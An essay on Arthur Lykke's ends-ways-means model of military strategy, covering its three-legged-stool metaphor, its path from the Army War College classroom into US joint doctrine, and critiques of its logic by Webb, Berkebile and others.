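# The ends–ways–means model of strategy and its critics

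## What the ends–ways–means model says

The ends–ways–means model describes what a strategy consists of. Ends are the objectives a strategist wants to achieve, ways are the courses of action that lead to them, and means are the resources those actions need, such as people, money and equipment. The three have to match, and any mismatch is a source of risk. Arthur F. Lykke Jr., a retired colonel who taught at the US Army War College, set out the model in "Defining Military Strategy", an article published in the Army journal Military Review in May 1989. The model is now the US military's standard description of strategy, though its critics include serving officers.

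The article began as a teaching text, "Toward an Understanding of Military Strategy". The War College kept using it under that title, and *U.S. Army War College Guide to Strategy* (Cerami and Holcomb, 2001) includes a version with slightly different wording. In a podcast by Lykke, Duckenfield and Whitt (2020), Lykke called it his "little 4-page magnum opus" and said it "was never meant to be the be all and the end all".

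Lykke complained that officers meant different things by "military strategy". The War College's glossary listed eight definitions. Some officers thought a strategy was lines on a map, and others thought it was "a laundry list of national objectives". People choosing between two strategies often could not compare them properly because the two addressed different factors. Lykke wanted officers to agree on a definition, on the basic elements of a strategy and on how those elements relate. The elements and their relation make up his model. He borrowed the definition approved by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services: military strategy is the art and science of employing a nation's armed forces to secure the objectives of national policy, by force or the threat of it.

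### The three terms

Lykke gave each term a general definition and then a military name. Freedman (2018) quotes the general definitions in *The Meaning of Strategy, Part II*. The examples come from the version Cerami and Holcomb printed.

| Term | General definition | Military name | Lykke's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends | "objectives toward which one strives" | Military objectives | Deter aggression, protect lines of communication, defend the homeland, restore lost territory, defeat an opponent |
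| Ways | "courses of action" | Military strategic concepts | Forward defence, strategic reserves, reinforcements, show of force, prepositioned stocks, collective security, security assistance |
| Means | "instruments by which some end can be achieved" | Military resources | Conventional and nuclear forces, active and reserve forces, weapons, manpower, the contributions of allies |

Lykke defined a military objective as "a specific mission or task to which military efforts and resources are applied". He gave the same account to the Senate Armed Services Committee in January 1987, in testimony quoted in *Rethinking Strategy*, Webb's (2019) thesis on the history of the model. His slides listed "deter war" and "defend U.S. territory" as sample objectives, and he told the senators that ends concern "what we are trying to do not how". Officers must translate political leaders' guidance into "feasible,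 doable military objectives". Lykke wrote that this guidance may be vague or hard to find, and that leaders may use armed force for economic or political purposes to which it is unsuited. Commanders then struggle to derive any feasible objective.

Ways are, as he told the senators, "where the how comes in". One of his examples, forward defence, means keeping troops and bases in or near the region under threat. Another, strategic reserves, means holding forces back, usually at home, and sending them where trouble starts. A third, prepositioned stocks, means equipment stored abroad for troops who will arrive later. Planners can combine such concepts, and a country can carry them out alone or with allies. Lykke warned his readers against "calling a strategic concept a strategy". Someone who announces a policy of forward defence has named a way, but still has to say what the forces are defending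 and which forces will do it.

The means are the resources that the course of action uses. Milevski (2020), in *Enunciating Strategy*, quotes Lykke's list: "manpower, materiel, money, forces, logistics, and so forth". Newcomers can confuse reserve forces with strategic reserves. Reserve forces are a means because they are part of a country's military manpower, whereas holding troops back as a strategic reserve is a way, since it is a decision about how to use them. The troops held back may be full-time regulars.

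Lykke expected readers to object to the third term on the grounds that resources support a strategy but are not part of it. He first cited two authorities. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*, the classic work of military theory, had said that the size of the forces "is indeed a vital part of strategy", and the American nuclear strategist Bernard Brodie had observed that in peacetime strategy is expressed largely in the choice of weapons systems. Lykke also gave two practical reasons. Planners who leave resources out may end up with what he called a strategy-capabilities mismatch, a plan that the available forces cannot carry out. He also hoped to correct the opposite habit, common in a large peacetime military, of arguing about the size and shape of the forces while neglecting their purpose. The practical reasons are better, since one can accept Brodie's remark about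 how strategy is expressed in peacetime without making weapons a component of strategy.

### The equation and the stool

Lykke presented the combination of the three terms in two ways. One is an equation:

Strategy = Ends + Ways + Means

Putting in the military names gives the version for armed forces:

Military strategy = Military objectives + Military strategic concepts + Military resources

Lykke also drew the model as a three-legged stool. The stool represents military strategy, and national security rests on it. The legs are labelled objectives, concepts and resources. The seat is level when the legs are equal and tilts when one is too short or too long. The angle of the tilt represents risk, which Lykke defined as "the possibility of loss or damage, or of not achieving an objective".

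The equation lists what a strategy must contain, so an officer can use it to check whether a document labeled a strategy has all three elements. Lykke applied this check to some well-known labels. In his view, the Johnson administration's "2½-war strategy", which became a "1½-war strategy" after China and the Soviet Union fell out, described how large a force to buy and was not a strategy. The stool adds the condition that the three elements be in balance, which a strategy can fail to meet even if it has all of them.

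Balance is hard to maintain because each element affects the others. Objectives and concepts require resources, and the available resources limit which objectives and concepts are realistic. The elements also change at different speeds. Lykke wrote that a government can adopt a new objective "in an instant" but needs far longer to change the forces that serve it.

For this reason he distinguished two levels of military strategy by their time horizon. An operational strategy covers the short term and is the basis for war plans, so it must rest on existing forces. A force developmental strategy covers the longer term and may call for forces that do not yet exist. A gap between plans and capabilities "may be disastrous" in an operational strategy but is normal in a force developmental strategy, whose purpose is to close it.

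### Military strategy and national strategy

In this model, military strategy is one part of national strategy, also called grand strategy. Lykke again used the official definition of national strategy as the art and science of developing and using a nation's political, economic and psychological powers, together with its armed forces, in peace and war, to secure national objectives. Military strategy has to support national strategy and comply with national policy, the broad course of action a government has adopted. In turn, what the armed forces can do affects what policy a government can sensibly adopt.

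At the Senate hearing, Lykke showed a slide that listed five elements of national power: political, economic, technological, military and socio-psychological. He then changed one word in the title, and the same five became the elements of national strategy. Senator Sam Nunn, the committee's chairman, interrupted to check that military strategy was one component among several, and Lykke agreed. Webb objects that Lykke gave no argument for the step from five kinds of power to five separate strategies. Greg Foster of the National Defense University, who testified on the same panel, rejected the separation and said that in the modern era strategy "can only be viewed as grand strategy". Lykke's own essay partly supports Foster's view. Lykke wrote that objectives in a military strategy "should be military in nature", but he conceded that purely military objectives are rare. The division does make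 clear who is responsible for what, since elected leaders set the policy and officers answer for the military objectives they derive from it.

Lykke claimed that the model applied well beyond the use of armed force. He wrote that the general equation can serve as a basis for "any type strategy", whether military, political or economic, depending on the kind of national power employed. He also thought it applied at every level of command, writing that strategists, corps commanders and squad leaders "are all concerned with ways to employ means to achieve ...". James Holcomb, in his chapter of Cerami and Holcomb's guide, extended the idea of balance to business and even personal strategies.

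Lykke never worked out a non-military case. Webb points out that the slides and the written statement for the Senate developed only the military version and did not say what the ends, ways and means of an economic or technological strategy would be. The definitions are broad enough to apply outside the military, since almost any deliberate undertaking has an aim, actions and resources. That makes it easy to accept that the model is general, but leaves open how much an economic planner would learn from it.

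### A worked example: the Carter Doctrine

Lykke illustrated the model with the Carter Doctrine. In January 1980, a month after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter declared that the United States would treat any outside attempt to gain control of the Persian Gulf region as an assault on its vital interests, and would repel it "by any means necessary, including military force". Lykke classed this as a statement of national policy and set out to devise a military strategy to implement it.

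Lykke began with the end. In his sentence, Carter promised to keep outsiders from taking control but named no military objective. Lykke read the promise as implying a further economic and political aim, secure access to Gulf oil. A general cannot plan an operation around "access to oil", so Lykke turned it into tasks that armed forces can perform: keep the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage out of the Gulf, open to shipping, and defend the key oil fields, refineries and ports.

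Lykke first proposed a rapid deployment force as the way. Its troops would belong to the strategic reserve and move to the Gulf in a crisis. Because the force would start so far from the fight, the most important means would be transport aircraft and ships, and the ability to project power at a distance. Lykke asked whether the United States had enough of these "to keep the stool level". He gave no figures, but he plainly doubted it.

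One remedy was to increase the means by buying more airlift and sealift. Lykke noted that building them might take years, while the commitment was already in force. For a strategy that had to work in the near term, he thought it might be wiser to change the concept instead. Under forward defence, the United States would station or deploy more of its forces in the region beforehand, so it would have less to transport in an emergency. This would change the ways so that the existing means could achieve the same ends.

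The Gulf case takes up one paragraph and is the only example in the essay that Lykke followed through ends, ways and means. It shows where he thought making strategy was difficult. The president had stated the policy in one sentence, but officers had to infer its aim and turn that into military tasks, and their first sensible concept might need ships and aircraft that did not yet exist. Elsewhere in the essay, Lykke raised another difficulty that also applies to the Gulf. A public warning like Carter's is meant to deter, but a country whose only strategy is deterrence has no good answer if deterrence fails, so it may need a strategy for fighting alongside it.

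### Forerunners

The idea that strategy connects means to purposes is much older than Lykke. Holcomb traces it to Clausewitz, who wrote of the political object of a war and the effort a state must make to attain it. But Freedman shows that from the Napoleonic Wars until after the First World War, writers who defined strategy concentrated on preparing forces for battle and left out political requirements. The British writer Basil Liddell Hart helped to change that with a 1929 book, which contained an early version of his definition of strategy as the art of distributing and applying military means so as to "fulfill the ends of policy". Lykke supports his claim that military objectives serve political ones with a passage in which Liddell Hart calls the military objective "only the means to a political end".

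Liddell Hart defined strategy as distributing and applying means to achieve ends. Lykke made the distributing and applying a third term, "ways". Webb regards "ways" as the new element in the model, absent from the classical texts. Lykke credited it to General Maxwell Taylor, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who according to the essay described strategy as objectives, ways and means on a visit to the War College in 1981. Webb searched the college's archive and found neither a transcript nor the file of letters and itineraries that the college kept for other speakers that year. The file may have been lost, but in his published writings Taylor balances only ends against means, so the case for him as the source rests on Lykke's word.

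Scholars disagree about what the new term displaced. Holcomb thinks that Clausewitz's "means" covered both resources and the courses of action that use them, and that Lykke simply separated the two. Milevski takes Clausewitz more literally, arguing that fighting was "the only possible means" and that Lykke replaced it with resources. He thinks that strategists who treat resources as the means may therefore forget the part that battle plays, and may assume that resources produce results by themselves.

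Holcomb defends the separation with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Kennedy administration had a clear end, getting the Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and adequate means. It still had six broad courses to choose from, which Holcomb takes from the political scientist Graham Allison: do nothing, apply diplomatic pressure, approach Fidel Castro in secret, invade, bomb, or blockade the island. A planner who compared only the end with the means would have found them in balance but learned nothing about which course to choose, although the courses carried different risks of failure.

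## How the model was written and became US military doctrine

Lykke began teaching strategy after the Army passed him over for command. He graduated from West Point in 1954, joined the field artillery and commanded a battalion in Vietnam and Cambodia. By the mid-1970s he was a colonel at the Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. When the Army left him off its list of colonels chosen for command, he concluded that he would not be promoted again. In *Lykke's Little Three-Legged Stool (Part I)* (2020), by Lykke, Duckenfield and Whitt, he recalled asking for a teaching post at the War College. A visiting personnel officer told him that the college took only "top files". A West Point classmate on the staff then spoke to Colonel Harry Ball, who ran the strategy department. Lykke, who had never been a student at the college, arrived in the summer of 1976 as an expert on Asia and the Pacific.

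Within weeks Ball asked Lykke to direct the teaching of military strategy, and mentioned that the commandant wanted a book on the subject. According to Webb, Lykke had to condense everything he read into a six-week course. He spent about a year in the college library and at lectures by visiting generals and admirals. One admiral said the Navy needed a maritime strategy, and therefore 600 ships. A few weeks later a Marine general told the same audience about an amphibious strategy, which also needed ships. Lykke told Ball that the speakers disagreed on what a strategy was.

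Lykke said the answer came to him in a dream at about two in the morning. He first saw the level stool with an American eagle, representing national security, on the seat. In a second picture, someone had sawn off part of the resources leg and the eagle was about to slide off. He got up and sketched both. The legs in the dream were labelled "objectives", "concepts" and "resources", terms in common use at the college. He later replaced them with "ends", "ways" and "means" because his father, a teacher, had always told him to keep things simple.

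This account does not fit well with the article's claim that the three terms came from Maxwell Taylor. Lykke may have chosen the words himself and then been glad to find that a famous general used them. Memories more than forty years old cannot settle the question, but they give Webb another reason to doubt that Taylor was the source.

Lykke sent drafts to students and colleagues and asked for comments. The historians were harder to persuade, and the director of the Military History Institute complained to the commandant, Major General Jack Merritt, that the college should be teaching strategy in historical sequence. Merritt called a meeting, let the director speak, and looked at Lykke, who shook his head. Merritt then announced that the college would "teach strategy Art's way".

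In about 1981 the editors of Parameters, the War College's own journal, turned down Lykke's article. Lykke told Webb that they neither accepted the model nor regarded him as an authority on strategy. Military Review rejected the article in March of that year because, as Lykke remembered it, the editor thought an article on strategy unsuitable for students at the Army's senior tactical school. By then the War College had already adopted the model, on its commandant's decision, as the basis of its strategy course, before any outside editor had approved it.

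### The Senate hearing of January 1987

Lykke retired from the Army in 1984 and stayed at the college as a civilian professor. In late 1986 Arnold Punaro, a senior aide to Senator Nunn, visited and wanted to hear only about strategy. Lykke gave him the usual fifteen-minute talk and then answered questions for about an hour. He was later invited to testify, which worried the Army's leaders. A general, whom Lykke remembered as Vice Chief of Staff Maxwell Thurman, came to ask what he planned to say. Lykke promised to define strategy and avoid current policy.

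Nunn's committee heard thirty-two witnesses over nearly four months. Lykke appeared on 13 January 1987, the day after Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger and immediately after former national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski. Lykke spoke first on a panel with one member from each of four military colleges. Nunn had asked the panel how senators should think about strategy and how strategic ideas should shape spending, and Lykke went through his slides of definitions.

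He also quoted what he called "some big hitters" in support: Taylor, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, Henry Eccles of the Naval War College and General Andrew Goodpaster, a former NATO commander. Another slide quoted Lykke, over the caption "What's he know?" Webb complains that the quotations have no sources and that the four men used different terms. Kahn spoke of objectives, tactics and means, and Eccles of objectives, a scheme or plan, and physical means. Goodpaster said that strategy covers what to do, how to do it and what to do it with.

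Webb is too strict about vocabulary. Goodpaster's version is the ends–ways–means model in everyday words, and Kahn's is close to it. If the quotations are genuine, other strategists also divided strategy into three parts. Webb's objection still holds on one point, because the quotations do not show that any of these strategists thought the three parts had to balance.

The other panellists each found something missing. Robert Wood of the Naval War College agreed that defining and linking objectives, concepts and means was central to making strategy. But he doubted that political leaders usually supply a clear end, since policy reflects a mixture of interests, values and assumptions. He also thought that general concepts such as forward defence were not enough, and that commanders needed "an array of operational alternatives and campaign options" for changing situations.

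Colonel Dennis Drew of the Air University said that Lykke's model left out the nature of the conflict, which affects ends, ways and means. A planner could therefore define all three and still prepare for the wrong kind of war. In a revolutionary war, governments have to coordinate political, economic and military action down to the battlefield, and the troops may need different training and equipment. In a nuclear war, planners would have almost no experience to base their choices on.

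Greg Foster, who wanted the senators to consider only grand strategy, denied that experts agreed on what "strategy" meant. He placed Lykke among the "traditionalists", who treat strategy as a mere instrument of policy, and warned that their approach would lead the committee back into the arguments about individual weapons programmes that Nunn had called the hearings to get away from. Foster also pointed out that Eccles, one of Lykke's own authorities, had defined strategy as the "comprehensive direction of power", which leaves no room for a separate military strategy.

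After the opening statements, the model disappeared from the discussion. The senators asked about matters such as the Soviet Union's grand strategy, and neither they nor the other panellists used Lykke's terms. Lykke spoke later in the session, but without using the model. Near the end, by his recollection, Nunn asked him what most hindered a national military strategy, and he replied that the services had to agree on a single one. Webb's own notes cite a late page of the transcript on which Lykke welcomed the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which required a national military strategy. Webb therefore overstates when he writes that Lykke "remained silent", which he attributes to Lykke's promise to the Army and his discomfort in quick exchanges. Webb also found no use of the model in the thirteen panels that followed.

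Testifying before the Senate still helped him. Parameters had considered him unqualified, but he could now say that the Senate had consulted him as an expert. The 1989 edition of his course reader mentioned the testimony in its note about the editor.

### The 1989 article and the course reader

Military Review published the article in May 1989, eight years after refusing it. Lykke had changed the title but little of the text. The editors made it the cover story, with the model redrawn as a Greek temple. In the same issue Henry Gole, a former War College instructor, called Lykke a "master teacher" who had reduced turgid commentary to a "back-of-the-envelope outline". Since the argument was nearly the same, the journal's decision must have changed mostly because of Lykke's standing and the editors' view of what readers needed.

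Lykke had a more direct influence inside the War College, where he edited *Military Strategy: Theory and Application*, the main reader for the strategy course. The book went through five editions in the 1980s, and the college sent copies to other Army libraries, including those at West Point and Fort Leavenworth. Lykke told Webb that he chose the articles himself and that the commandant's signature was a formality.

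Webb compares the first of these editions, from 1982, with the fifth, from 1989. The 1982 reader opened with four authors who disagreed with Lykke or complicated his view, and placed Lykke's own article after them. Maurice Matloff, a former chief historian of the Army, argued that military strategy could no longer be separated from national strategy. In a 1949 speech, the historian Edward Mead Earle told naval officers that strategy increasingly involved economic, psychological and political factors. Trevor Dupuy surveyed ten military theorists and dismissed Liddell Hart, one of Lykke's favourites. Thomas Etzold took from Clausewitz the lesson that the relation between ends and means is almost certain to break down in war.

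| | 1982 edition | 1989 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Matloff, Earle, Dupuy and Etzold | Lykke's own articles |
| Authors on the fundamentals of strategy | American, British, French, Swedish and Israeli | American and British |
| Pages on nuclear strategy | 31 | Nearly 130 |
| Pages on limited war | 36 | 36 |
| Clausewitz and Jomini | Yehoshafat Harkabi's comparison of how they used theory | Short summaries by Patrick Cronin and J. D. Hittle |

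None of the four opening authors remained by 1989. Webb concludes that Lykke removed writers who contradicted him and chose others who kept military and national strategy separate. The removals are documented, and they matter because a student in 1989 read about the model first, without the historical chapter that would have raised doubts about it.

Lykke's motive is less certain, since Webb cites no letter or editorial note giving his reasons. Lykke told Webb that he had moved his own articles to the front because a Marine on the faculty suggested it. He had already done so in the second edition, in 1983. Some independent writers remained, among them the British historian Michael Howard and Harkabi, who now wrote on nuclear war.

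Webb's figures also make the change look sharper than it was. He counts four articles by civilians out of thirty-one, but according to a footnote, this excludes six articles by civilians on nuclear strategy. With those included, civilians wrote ten of thirty-seven. Webb also lists the books that students read alongside the 1982 edition, including *On War*, but gives no such list for 1989, so readers cannot tell how much the students' reading as a whole had narrowed.

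### Why it suited the Army of the 1980s

Webb argues that the model succeeded mainly because the Army of that decade expected wars in which ends, ways and means would all be clear. Political leaders had given it two main tasks, to protect access to Gulf oil and to deter or fight the Soviet Union in Central Europe. Both could be turned into military objectives. President Reagan raised military spending by about seven per cent a year between 1981 and 1986, which supplied the means.

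The model's "ways" came from the Army's manuals. After Vietnam, General William DePuy and his successors at the Army's training and doctrine command rebuilt the service around Field Manual 100-5, its main guide to operations. The 1982 edition introduced AirLand Battle, a plan for beating a larger Soviet force by combining ground troops with air power and striking deep behind the front. These manuals dealt with large conventional battles, in which political questions seemed less pressing, and barely covered guerrilla war. An officer trained on them would see nothing odd in a model that separated military strategy from the rest of strategy.

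Webb suspects a closer connection. In August 1976 DePuy wrote to a retired general that he would propose turning the War College "more toward operational problems", and Webb thinks this probably led Ball to give Lykke his assignment. The dates fit, but no document links the letter to Ball, and Lykke remembered only that the commandant wanted a book. If DePuy did prompt the work, the 1982 reader fit his wishes poorly, because it included historians and foreign theorists.

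Webb's last piece of evidence is the Weinberger Doctrine, six conditions for sending American troops to fight, which Weinberger announced in a speech in November 1984. A vital interest had to be at stake, and the country had to commit itself wholeheartedly and intend to win. It had to have clear political and military objectives and enough forces to reach them. Leaders had to keep reassessing the relation between the objectives and the forces, and adjust it if necessary. They also had to have reasonable assurance of support from the public and Congress, and to use force only as a last resort.

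To Army officers this sounded like a promise that they would receive clear ends and ample means before any war began. The condition about reassessment is even closer to Lykke's model, since it requires leaders to do what his stool illustrates. But the speech came about three years after the War College had built its course on the model, so it can help explain why officers kept finding the model sensible but not why the college adopted it.

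### From the classroom into doctrine

Doctrine consists of the officially published principles that guide how armed forces plan and act. Webb traces the three terms through several of these texts. Field Manual 5-0, the Army's 2010 guide to planning and running operations, states that all plans "seek a balance for combining ends, ways, and means against risk", which is close to Lykke's own language. The 2017 edition of Joint Publication 5-0, which governs planning across all the services, describes planning as working out how to use military capabilities to achieve objectives while considering the risks. It labels the "how" as the ways, the capabilities as the means and the objectives as the ends. In Joint Doctrine Note 1-18, a discussion paper on strategy from April 2018, the Joint Chiefs wrote that all strategies share "the same fundamental logic of ends, ways, and means".

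None of these texts cites Lykke. They surround the terms with quotations from Sun Tzu, Clausewitz and Liddell Hart. Webb objects that this gives a teaching device from the late Cold War an ancient pedigree, and he is right that it hides the model's age. It also obscures exactly how the terms got from the classroom into the manuals. The obvious route is through War College graduates who went on to write or approve doctrine, but Webb's research stops at 1989 and he does not follow them.

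In December 2019 the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Note 2-19 Strategy* replaced the 2018 paper. It tells strategists to ask what the desired ends are, what ways lead there, what means are available and what the risks are. The note calls the model "the basic construct of modern strategy" but adds that "it alone is inadequate to turn ideas into action". It also partly answers the objections of 1987, saying that officers should never develop a military strategy in isolation from the other elements of national power and that a strategy that does not suit its environment will probably fail. Webb had finished his thesis six months earlier, so his charge that doctrine had quietly kept Lykke's separation of military from national strategy does not take the 2019 note into account.

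The note also divides the three terms among different documents. The president's National Security Strategy supplies the ends, and the National Military Strategy, which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs sends to Congress, supplies the means. In Lykke's Gulf example, one strategist considered all three together and could change the concept when there were too few ships. If separate offices write the ends and the means at different times, someone still has to compare them.

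Two teachers at the Air Command and Staff College, Mezzell and Hutto (2021), compared the new note with its predecessor in *JDN 2-19* and preferred the older one. The 2018 note listed a dozen strategic approaches, from observing and accommodating an opponent to subduing or eradicating one. The 2019 note describes only three: assuring allies, coercing opponents and taking forcible action. The earlier writers warned against any "magic formula" for calculating risk, while the later ones refer readers to a formal method. Mezzell and Hutto fear that the armed forces are slipping back towards a habit of seeking advantage for its own sake, which could alarm rivals and start arms races.

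They are right that the list of approaches became shorter, but some of their case depends on how they quote the note. They report that it requires "friendly advantages . . . at the expense of the competitor or adversary". In the full sentence, strategies seek to "create or preserve" such advantages, and the ellipsis removes the words "if necessary" before the mention of an opponent's expense. They also write that the note calls calculations of ends, ways and means "inadequate", but the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote only that the model is inadequate by itself.

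Webb blames the ends–ways–means model for cutting military planning off from politics. Mezzell and Hutto see the opposite danger, that officers will stop connecting means to political ends, and they think the 2018 note kept politicians involved because it repeatedly returned to that connection. The same three terms can evidently support a broad or narrow view of strategy, depending on who writes the rest of the text.

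These documents differ in authority. Joint doctrine is "official advice", and a commander's judgment comes first in every situation, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Home* page. Joint doctrine notes rank lower and have no authority. Note 2-19 was still on the Joint Chiefs' *Joint Doctrine Notes and Guides* page at the end of 2025, six years after its release, and was the only note there.

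Joint Publication 5-0 matters more. The 2017 edition was the fifth version of joint planning doctrine since 1995 (Townsend, 2017, *Joint Publication 5-0, Joint Planning*). The Lightning Press' *JFODS6*, a commercial handbook for officers, dates a newer edition to December 2020. In 2026 the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* page still called the publication the "keystone document" for planning. According to a chart in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Pubs* (2025), readers need a military access card to open the current joint publications, so the public cannot easily check whether the 2017 sentence is still in the current edition.

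### From balance to alignment

The War College eventually stopped assigning Lykke's article, according to Jacqueline Whitt, who taught strategy there. Students instead read about its development and influence in an essay by Richard Yarger, and discussed the stool as one metaphor among several. Whitt described this in an essay first published around 2017 in War Room, the college's online journal, where she was replying to Major M. L. Cavanaugh, who wanted the Army to discard the model.

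The college had also changed its definition of strategy to the "alignment" of ends, ways and means, "informed by risk". Whitt considered this significantly different from balancing them. The two do differ, because shortening all three legs can level a stool, whereas alignment requires actions and resources to be directed at the goal. The definition does not tell students how to check for alignment, so the college taught a separate test of whether a strategy is suitable, acceptable and feasible, and how much risk it carries.

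The stool was still familiar in 2020, when Mark Duckenfield, who chaired the strategy department, said in *Lykke's Little Three-Legged Stool (Part 2)*, by Lykke, Duckenfield and Whitt, that he doubted any student graduated without knowing it. Seminars gave their instructors lopsided stools as presents, and classes used the model as a starting point for discussion. In July 2026, a description of the college's strategy course on War Room's *National Security Policy and Strategy* page covered the strategic environment, the making of policy and the content of strategy documents. It didn't mention any model, so it is unclear whether students still begin with Lykke's.

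### Circumstance or merit

Webb concludes that the model prevailed "not because it was a good model" but because of Lykke's position and the unusual conditions of the 1980s. His evidence about Lykke's position is strong. Lykke taught for years at a college where students, staff and commandants kept changing, he controlled the main textbook, and a commandant settled the dispute with the historians without asking Lykke to argue his case.

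The conditions of the 1980s explain less about why the model lasted. They had largely disappeared by 1991, when the Soviet Union collapsed, but the doctrine writers still used the three terms in 2010, 2017, 2018 and 2019, after long wars in Iraq and Afghanistan that were very different from the expected battle in Germany. Habit or usefulness may explain this, but a study that ends in 1989 cannot show which.

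Webb also judges the model only by whether it is a sound theory of strategy. Ball, however, had asked for a way to teach strategy in six weeks to officers who could not agree on what the word meant. A short list that students remember has merit for that purpose, and even Wood accepted the list before explaining why it was not enough. Webb himself calls the model sufficient for the 1980s.

His least convincing claim is that it "contributed significantly" to thirty years of American failure to turn battlefield success into lasting results, from Somalia to Iraq. He examines none of these wars. Whitt had already answered a similar charge from Cavanaugh by listing other possible causes, including domestic politics, relations between civilian and military leaders, and the difficulty of the task.

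Lykke defended the model modestly, saying he had never meant it as "the be-all and end-all" and inviting critics to help improve it. As evidence he pointed to the article's original title, which described it only as a move "toward" an understanding. He also argued that the model could not be all that bad if the War College had used it for almost forty years. This does not answer Webb, who tries to explain that long use by other causes. Lykke had not always been so modest. By 1989 he had moved the model to the front of the reader, and for Military Review he dropped "toward" from the article's title.

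## Is strategy a sum? The equation and the meaning of "ways"

Lykke gave two accounts of how ends, ways and means combine. In his equation they add up to a strategy, while in his stool analogy they must be equal. He never explained how the two accounts fit together. In conference slides, Webb (2019) listed "two different formulas" among the model's weaknesses.

To see the difference, suppose a reviewer scores a strategy's ends, ways and means from 0 (missing) to 10. The reviewer could then add the three scores, multiply them, take the lowest, or measure the gap between the highest and the lowest, where a gap of 0 corresponds to a level stool.

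| Ends, ways, means (illustrative scores) | Sum | Product | Lowest score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 9, 9 | 27 | 729 | 9 | 0 |
| 9, 3, 9 | 21 | 243 | 3 | 6 |
| 6, 6, 6 | 18 | 216 | 6 | 0 |
| 9, 0, 9 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

Adding the scores rates a plan with a fine objective, ample forces and no idea how to use them (9, 0, 9) as highly as a plan that is decent throughout (6, 6, 6). Multiplying the scores gives the first plan 0, and so does taking the lowest. Its gap is also the widest in the table, so the stool would tilt badly. But a reviewer who looked only at the tilt could not tell a plan scoring 2, 2 and 2 from one scoring 9, 9 and 9, because both are perfectly balanced. Multiplication ranks a plan scoring 9, 3 and 9 above 6, 6 and 6, because the strong ends and means make up for the weak course of action, while taking the lowest score ranks it below.

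Lykke's claims fit different rules. When he denied that the "2½-war strategy" was a strategy, he treated all three elements as necessary, which fits the product or the lowest score. His remark that resources limit which objectives are realistic fits the lowest score best, because a clearer objective does not help troops who cannot reach the Gulf. His stool comparison fits the balance rule. None of these claims fits the sum, so the plus signs make sense only if they mean "and".

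What the scores measure also matters. If they measure quality, then 2, 2 and 2 is a bad plan and balance is a poor test. But Lykke allowed that a leg can be too long as well as too short. An objective can be too ambitious, though hardly too good, so the legs seem to stand for how much a country wants and how much it has to get it with. On that reading, 2, 2 and 2 may be perfectly sound, like sending a few helicopters to evacuate an embassy. The sum becomes an even worse test, because a government could raise its total simply by wanting more. Ways are also hard to score on this reading, because forward defence differs from a strategic reserve in kind rather than amount.

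### Webb's and Berkebile's objections

In his thesis, Webb objects to the equation because a sum does not fall to zero when one term is missing, whereas a strategy without an end, a way or the necessary means would be useless. The table supports him if one reads the equation as arithmetic. He objects to the stool because balance among the three elements does not guarantee that the strategy will achieve its objective. He adds that the stool risks separating war from its purpose, despite Clausewitz's warning that one can never consider means in isolation from their purpose.

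That last step goes too far if it means the stool leaves out purpose, since one of its legs is objectives, though these are military objectives. Suppose a government wants a hostile regime to give up a weapons programme. Its generals make capturing the capital their objective, choose a workable concept and have plenty of troops. The stool balances whether or not taking the capital would end the programme. According to Webb, Richard Berkebile used the same passage of Clausewitz in "Military Strategy Revisited" (Military Review online, May 2018). Berkebile concluded that Lykke's idea of a military end state suits only conflicts close to purely military, traditional warfare between states.

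Jacqueline Whitt, defending the model in War Room, described the equation and the stool as two metaphors. Clausewitz compared war to a duel, a chameleon, commerce and a card game, and readers accept that each comparison covers only part of the subject. This is a fair answer to the simple complaint that Lykke had two formulas. It is less helpful to an officer who wants to judge a plan, because the two metaphors can rank the same plans in opposite orders. A plan whose ends, ways and means score 9, 3 and 9 has a higher sum than one that scores 2, 2 and 2, but the second plan makes the level stool.

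Berkebile also objects that the three terms are not independent. Webb takes up the point, calling the problem multicollinearity, a term from statistics. A researcher might score many past strategies to estimate how much each element contributed to success. If planners usually chose their ways and means to suit their ends, the three scores would rise and fall together, and the researcher could not separate their effects. Berkebile writes that this makes it difficult to discern "the relative importance and effect of ends, ways, or means". The problem would get worse as strategists more closely followed Lykke's advice to keep the legs equal.

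As a criticism of a definition, this is weaker than it sounds. Lykke was not estimating anything, and a cook can list flour and yeast as ingredients of bread without knowing how much each contributes to the loaf. A stronger objection to the equation is that its terms depend on one another. In an ordinary sum, each term contributes the same amount whatever the others are, but the value of a fleet of transport aircraft depends on the ways chosen. A small fleet might score 3 out of 10 for means if the troops start in the United States, and 8 if most of them are already near the Gulf. A planner therefore has to choose the ways before scoring the means.

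The official definitions also make ways depend on ends and means. The Joint Chiefs' note on strategy, *JDN 1-18* (2018), tells strategists to design "the ways to use the means to attain the desired ends". It is reasonable to define a way as a relation between means and ends, but a way then cannot be a third item of the same sort.

### Part of a strategy, or all of it?

Lykke added "ways" to the older pair of ends and means, so his model depends heavily on what he meant by the word. Webb finds several descriptions of ways in the 1989 article: courses of action, "various methods of applying military force", an examination of courses of action, and military strategic concepts. The third is odd, since a planner examines courses of action before choosing a way.

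Webb also denies that a course of action and a strategic concept are the same. A commander develops a course of action from an estimate of the situation, a formal assessment of particular circumstances. Strategic concepts are general approaches, such as mobilization or a show of force, and may come from doctrine. Lykke did not say who develops them, how to combine them or how to tell whether one suits a particular situation.

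Lykke's wording allows a partial defence. He told the Senate that a strategic concept is the course of action a commander accepts "as the result of the estimate of the strategic situation". He may have meant that a general idea becomes a course of action once someone has assessed the circumstances and adopted it. But his examples are still only general ideas. "Forward defence" does not specify which troops go to which ports, or what they do if an attack comes.

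A more serious doubt is whether a way is a part of a strategy or the strategy itself. Lykke told the senators that some people call each of these concepts a strategy, and then, as Webb notes, he neither built on the remark nor refuted it. If those people are right, the equation becomes:

Strategy = Ends + Strategy + Means

This defines strategy in terms of itself. Taken as arithmetic, it would also require the ends and the means to cancel out. Webb suspects a logical fallacy here and, in the slides, lists a "circular definition" among the model's faults.

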